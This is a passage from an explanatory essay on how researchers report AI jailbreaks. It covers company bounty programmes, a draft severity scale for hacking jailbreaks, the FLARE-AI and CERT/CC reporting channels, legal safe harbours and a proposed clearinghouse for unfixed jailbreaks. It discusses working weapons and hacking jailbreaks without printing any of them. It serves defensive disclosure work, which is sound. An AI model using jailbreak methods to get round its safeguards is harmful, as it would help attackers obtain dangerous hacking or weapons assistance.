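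This is a sensible way to recruit testers, but it doesn't suit someone who already has a finding. A person who discovers a jailbreak in March can't report it to a programme that opens in June. If they do get in, the agreement may stop them from discussing a finding they were previously free to discuss.

Confidentiality agreements cause the most trouble when a jailbreak works on more than one company's models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the agreements leave it unclear whether a participant may warn a second company that has the same weakness. If a participant reads them cautiously and tells only the first company, that company is protected but the others stay exposed. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell a company what is wrong with it, especially when they might not get paid.

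Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme, which opened in July 2026, has much better terms. Anyone can submit a hacking jailbreak for Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, report it to other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing. But the programme doesn't pay, and jailbreakers who want money have to give up control over publication.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave doubt that Anthropic treats the two subjects differently because one is more dangerous. They point out that the cyber programme followed the government order that took Fable 5 offline, which gave the company a strong incentive to show it handled such reports well. If they are right, other developers may not open similar programmes until they have a crisis of their own.

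OpenAI has raised the top reward in its general bug bounty, which is for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The programme originally excluded jailbreaks, so a researcher who has found one may want to check the current scope before counting on the money.

Anthropic accepts reports of other jailbreaks of its models by email. Its main bug bounty policy, last changed in May 2026, excludes jailbreaks but asks people to email them with enough detail for staff to reproduce them (Anthropic). Anthropic had already invited reports of safety problems by email in 2024. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate slightly, in Anthropic's case, when they claim that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to send a weapons jailbreak. They still have a point, because an email address alone isn't much of a procedure.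 Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, but that promise is in a policy about flaws in its code and servers and may not apply to jailbreaks.

Ordinary email is also a poor way to send a working weapons jailbreak. As when asking for advice, the first message should leave out the prompt and ask for a secure way to send it. That way, if nobody replies, the prompt isn't left in an inbox that many employees may be able to read.

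### How Anthropic's severity scale works

A researcher who disagrees with a company about how serious a jailbreak is needs something to argue from. Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking jailbreaks in July 2026, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from 0, for information only, to 4, for critical, and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores:

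- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models.
- Breadth is how many different attacks or targets it works for.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

Graders add the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it, for example if the company has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and the jailbreak gets a 0 overall, however broad or easy it is.

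Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December of that year would have been serious if no other tool could. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. A researcher judging added risk has to make a similar comparison. By the same rule, the Amazon finding that led to Fable 5's withdrawal would probably score at the bottom of the scale, because Anthropic found that weaker models could do everything in the report. A government that disagreed would at least have to say which score it thought was wrong.

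A jailbreak gets a discoverability score of zero if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the highest score if anybody can read it online. This fairly measures the danger today. But if the company fixes the highest-scoring jailbreaks first, a researcher who keeps quiet may wait longer for a fix than one who posts the prompt. Graders could correct for this by also recording the score the jailbreak would get if it leaked.

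The scale is mostly useful if companies act on it. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and said it was setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. However, Anthropic still grades the reports about its own model. Publishing the grading rules makes an unfair grade easier to challenge, but only for hacking, since no comparable public scale exists for biological or chemical weapons.

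### Companies that exclude jailbreaks

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google argues that fixes take long-term work. That might explain a slow repair, but it is a strange reason not to accept the report, because a company can use a description of a jailbreak to watch for misuse long before it has a full fix.

Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal. Google doesn't acknowledge reports that an answer is unsafe, and it tells people who use the legal form that it may not act. Neither option lets the user explain the method. Someone with a universal jailbreak would have to flag one bad answer at a time and hope that somebody at Google noticed that the same method had produced them all.

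SpaceXAI at least gives an address for safety problems, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply from it. He and Gleave suggest that some companies may avoid acknowledging reports because a record of a known risk could later help victims prove negligence. This is plausible, but a company with too few staff to answer reports would be silent too, and an outsider cannot tell which explanation is right.

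A researcher can't learn much about companies' reporting channels from their safety grades. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment in summer 2026, although OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreak reports and Google excludes them.

### One report for many companies

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, a researcher who wants to warn them all has to find each company's channel and fill in its form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields and asked for different information. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. *AI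 Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

They built FLARE-AI to replace this with a single form and released it on 1 July 2026, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The reporter can then download the finished report without leaving a copy on the server, or choose organisations to receive it.

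CERT/CC is one of those organisations. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that specialists there review each report and, if they think it is justified, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a public identification number and check other products for the same flaw. This help would have saved Kuszmar most of his search.

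FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it came out, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports through it. A researcher shouldn't assume that a company has the report just because it was listed. It is safer to download the report and send it directly to the most important recipients as well.

Anyone reporting a hazardous jailbreak through FLARE-AI should check the list of recipients. FLARE-AI preselects them based on what the report describes, and they can include incident databases, some of which publish what they receive. Publication is useful for reports about a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but a reporter could accidentally make an unfixed jailbreak public. The reporter can deselect the databases, or leave the prompt out of the report and offer it separately to people who can fix the problem.

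### Legal risk and safe harbours

None of these routes is much use to a researcher who is afraid to admit what they did. Testing safeguards breaks most companies' usage rules, so reporting a finding means admitting to a violation. In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to take legal action against people doing good-faith safety research or suspend their accounts. The promise not to suspend accounts matters more than it may seem to, because a company can suspend an account in seconds, while a lawsuit is expensive and embarrassing for both sides.

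The idea gained supporters the following year. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) announced *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 people from machine learning, law, security, social science and policy. The paper lists the lack of legal protection for outside testers as one of three main obstacles to fixing AI flaws, along with poor reporting infrastructure and the absence of a reporting culture. In return for protection, testers would avoid harming real users, respect privacy and give companies a chance to fix a flaw before publishing it.

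Anthropic has gone part of the way. In its bug bounty policy it promises not to take legal action against researchers who make a good-faith effort to follow its rules. Several limits make this less reassuring for a jailbreaker:

- Anthropic alone decides whether somebody acted in good faith.
- The promise concerns legal action, with no mention of account suspensions.
- The policy excludes jailbreaks from the programme, so the promise may not cover them at all.
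- Researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as they need to in order to prove that it exists.

The last rule makes sense for a server, where one successful break-in proves the flaw and a second is probably snooping, but it fits jailbreaks badly. To show that a jailbreak is universal, a researcher has to ask for many forbidden answers on different subjects, and a company could reasonably say that the first ten were enough. A safe harbour for jailbreaks should therefore specify how many test requests are allowed, or let the researcher and the company agree on a number in advance.

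Anthropic can also make promises only about its own actions, so it can't protect a tester from another company or a prosecutor. This is most serious for child sexual abuse material, because possessing the evidence or sending it to a company as proof may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that only one of the 12 systems they surveyed gave guidance about such material. FLARE-AI doesn't accept these reports and sends people to the appropriate authorities. A researcher whose tests could produce such images needs legal advice before starting, since no reporting channel can remove the legal risk afterwards.

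In mid-2026 Longpre and colleagues still called safe harbours essential, and acknowledged that a better reporting form doesn't settle who is liable. Until companies make clearer promises, an anonymous report through CERT/CC is probably the best choice for someone with a serious finding and a real fear of reprisals, though the company may still be able to identify them by searching its logs for the prompt.

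### Narrower agreements and a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to begin by changing their own programmes. Confidentiality agreements would cover full prompts and harmful answers, but participants could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They could also warn governments and other affected companies at any time. Each company would publish its grading rules in enough detail for an outside specialist to apply them, and an independent expert would hear appeals. Overruling the expert would require a senior manager's approval, and the case would count in published statistics. Programmes would stay open all year and cover hacking and weapons.

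Companies could make most of these changes quickly, and Anthropic already accepts hacking reports on similar terms. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a general description, because a company that dislikes the publicity can claim that almost any sentence would help attackers. If the company had two weeks to object to particular passages and had to explain how each would help attackers, it could still keep dangerous details private but couldn't block the whole account.

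In the longer term they propose a clearinghouse, a third party that would do for jailbreaks roughly what CERT/CC does for software vulnerabilities. It would check who submitters are and grade their reports by a standard that all the leading companies helped write. It would then notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a fix. After the embargo, the researcher could publish, with credit and a reward, and the clearinghouse would release figures on how often each model failed and how long fixes took.

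CERT/CC and FLARE-AI already do some of the work of receiving and delivering reports. They don't pay researchers, and nobody publishes repair times for each model. Barton-Cooper had to rerun his jailbreak to find out whether companies had fixed it, so a clearinghouse would be an improvement even if it only told submitters when a repair was complete.

Telling governments at the same time as companies is a riskier part of the plan. In June 2026, officials had Fable 5 taken offline about a day after they received a report about it. A jailbreaker who dislikes bans might refuse to use a clearinghouse that sends every report to the government. But officials would get an independent grade with each report, which they didn't have in June. A clearinghouse could reduce the risk of overreaction by waiting a day or two for the grade before telling anyone except the affected companies, unless somebody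 was already exploiting the jailbreak.

The US government is also setting up its own clearinghouse, under an executive order of 2 June 2026, to handle cybersecurity vulnerabilities across federal agencies. Anthropic has said it will take part. The clearinghouse might eventually accept jailbreak reports too, but some researchers would be reluctant to use it because of its ties to the officials who can restrict a model.

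### Who would pay, and why companies would join

Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect the participating companies to fund the rewards. They don't say who would pay the staff, who would need to include chemists, biologists and hackers able to judge whether a model's answers would really help someone. If the companies pay for everything, they might threaten to leave after a bad grade. Fixed contributions over several years, based on a company's size and not on how many reports it receives, would weaken that threat. Government funding would avoid the problem, but a new administration could end it or demand early access to reports. CERT/CC acknowledges sponsorship by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, in its notes on Kuszmar's jailbreaks, so the existing system already depends on government funding to some extent. A mixture of the two seems best, with neither source so large that the organisation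 would have to close without it.

Companies have some reasons to join. They would hear about jailbreaks found on competitors' models that also work on their own, and get reports that a specialist had already checked instead of raw screenshots. Some already share some information about threats from advanced AI through a system at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, Mistral and DeepSeek aren't members, though, and outsiders can't see how much the members use the system.

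The published statistics would make companies with strong safeguards look good but discourage those with weak safeguards, which most need to join. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think legal and regulatory pressure will push companies to take part, although they also argue that fear of liability makes companies ignore reports. Both effects are possible, because a company may prefer not to have read a report if it expects nobody to learn about it, but ignoring the report looks much worse in court once an independent body has a dated record of delivering it. The clearinghouse would therefore give even companies that never signed up a reason not to ignore the reports it sent them.

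In March and April 2025, CERT/CC notified seven companies, whether or not they wanted to hear from it. Six of the seven have no statement in its record, which shows the limit of this approach. Large customers, including governments, could add pressure by refusing to buy a model whose developer doesn't respond to a clearinghouse like CERT/CC. This would be milder than taking a model offline.

### Guarding a store of working jailbreaks

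A clearinghouse would hold many jailbreaks that companies hadn't yet fixed, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger in any central collection of flaws. It is one reason FLARE-AI doesn't keep reports.

Employees might also leak a prompt. Suppose five people at each company see it, and each has a 99 per cent chance of keeping it secret, independently of the others. If the researcher tells one company, the chance of a leak is about 5 per cent. If a clearinghouse tells ten companies, 50 people see the prompt and the chance rises to about 39 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a leak to a colleague is less serious than a leak to a criminal, but sending every report to every company clearly makes a leak more likely.

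The clearinghouse could test the prompt itself and tell only the companies whose models failed. If three of the ten were affected, the chance of a leak would fall to about 14 per cent. The clearinghouse could also withhold the full prompt until a company had named the people who would work on the fix.

The clearinghouse shouldn't keep most of what it stores for long. Once every affected company has blocked a jailbreak, the clearinghouse can delete the prompt and keep the grade, the dates and a cryptographic hash, which would still let the researcher prove what they had reported. Graders should delete the model's answers even sooner, as soon as they have agreed on a score. Graders of a weapons jailbreak have to read the answers to decide whether they would work, and correct instructions stay dangerous after every company has blocked the prompt that produced them.

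Part of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan conflicts with early deletion. They want the clearinghouse to host shared collections of jailbreaks so that companies can train better filters, which requires keeping many examples. A company could train its filter on the clearinghouse's computers and take away only the finished filter. That would be slower and less convenient, but a thief would have only one place to break into, because the companies wouldn't hold their own copies.

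### Models that nobody can recall

A clearinghouse works much less well for models that people can download, because nobody can do anything about the copies on private computers. This limitation matters more as China embraces such models, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* warns that they are easier to manipulate than closed ones. The developer can still use a report to improve the next version, and companies that run the model for customers on their own servers can add filters, so a good coordinator would notify both.

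An embargo with a set end date makes little sense for a flaw that nobody can fix. A jailbreak that affects both closed and downloadable models can seem fixed too early, because the prompt may still work on millions of downloaded copies when the last company announces its repair. The researcher can then publish a redacted account, but the prompt itself should have no automatic release date.

Developers of the next downloadable model need the withheld material to check whether they have fixed the weakness, and other researchers may want it to study why the weakness exists. Gated access would give it to both groups, but a lone researcher would have to vet applicants for as long as the model stayed in use. It is better to hand that job to an organisation with the resources to do it, under a written agreement about who may apply, who decides, and what happens to the material if the organisation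 closes.

Such an organisation could offer three levels of access. Anybody could read the results. People with a confirmed identity and a specific purpose could see a few examples with the worst details removed, and only a handful could have the working prompt. The organisation should record every copy it gives out, to help trace any leak.

Gatekeepers are likely to prefer applicants with a well-known employer because such applicants are easy to check. FAR.AI, for instance, asks anyone requesting its unredacted audit to name their organisation. Applied strictly, such a rule would shut out the sort of person who found the jailbreak. Instead, two approved researchers could vouch for an independent one, and lose their own access if that person leaked the material.

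Many applicants don't need the prompt. A developer who wants to test a new filter can send it to the organisation, which runs the jailbreaks against it and returns a score and a general description of the failures. The developer never receives the prompt and so can't leak it. This wouldn't help a scientist who wants to examine the prompt itself, and the organisation would have to pay for computers and staff. But it would reduce the number of people holding a copy, which is about the only thing anyone can still control once the model has been released.
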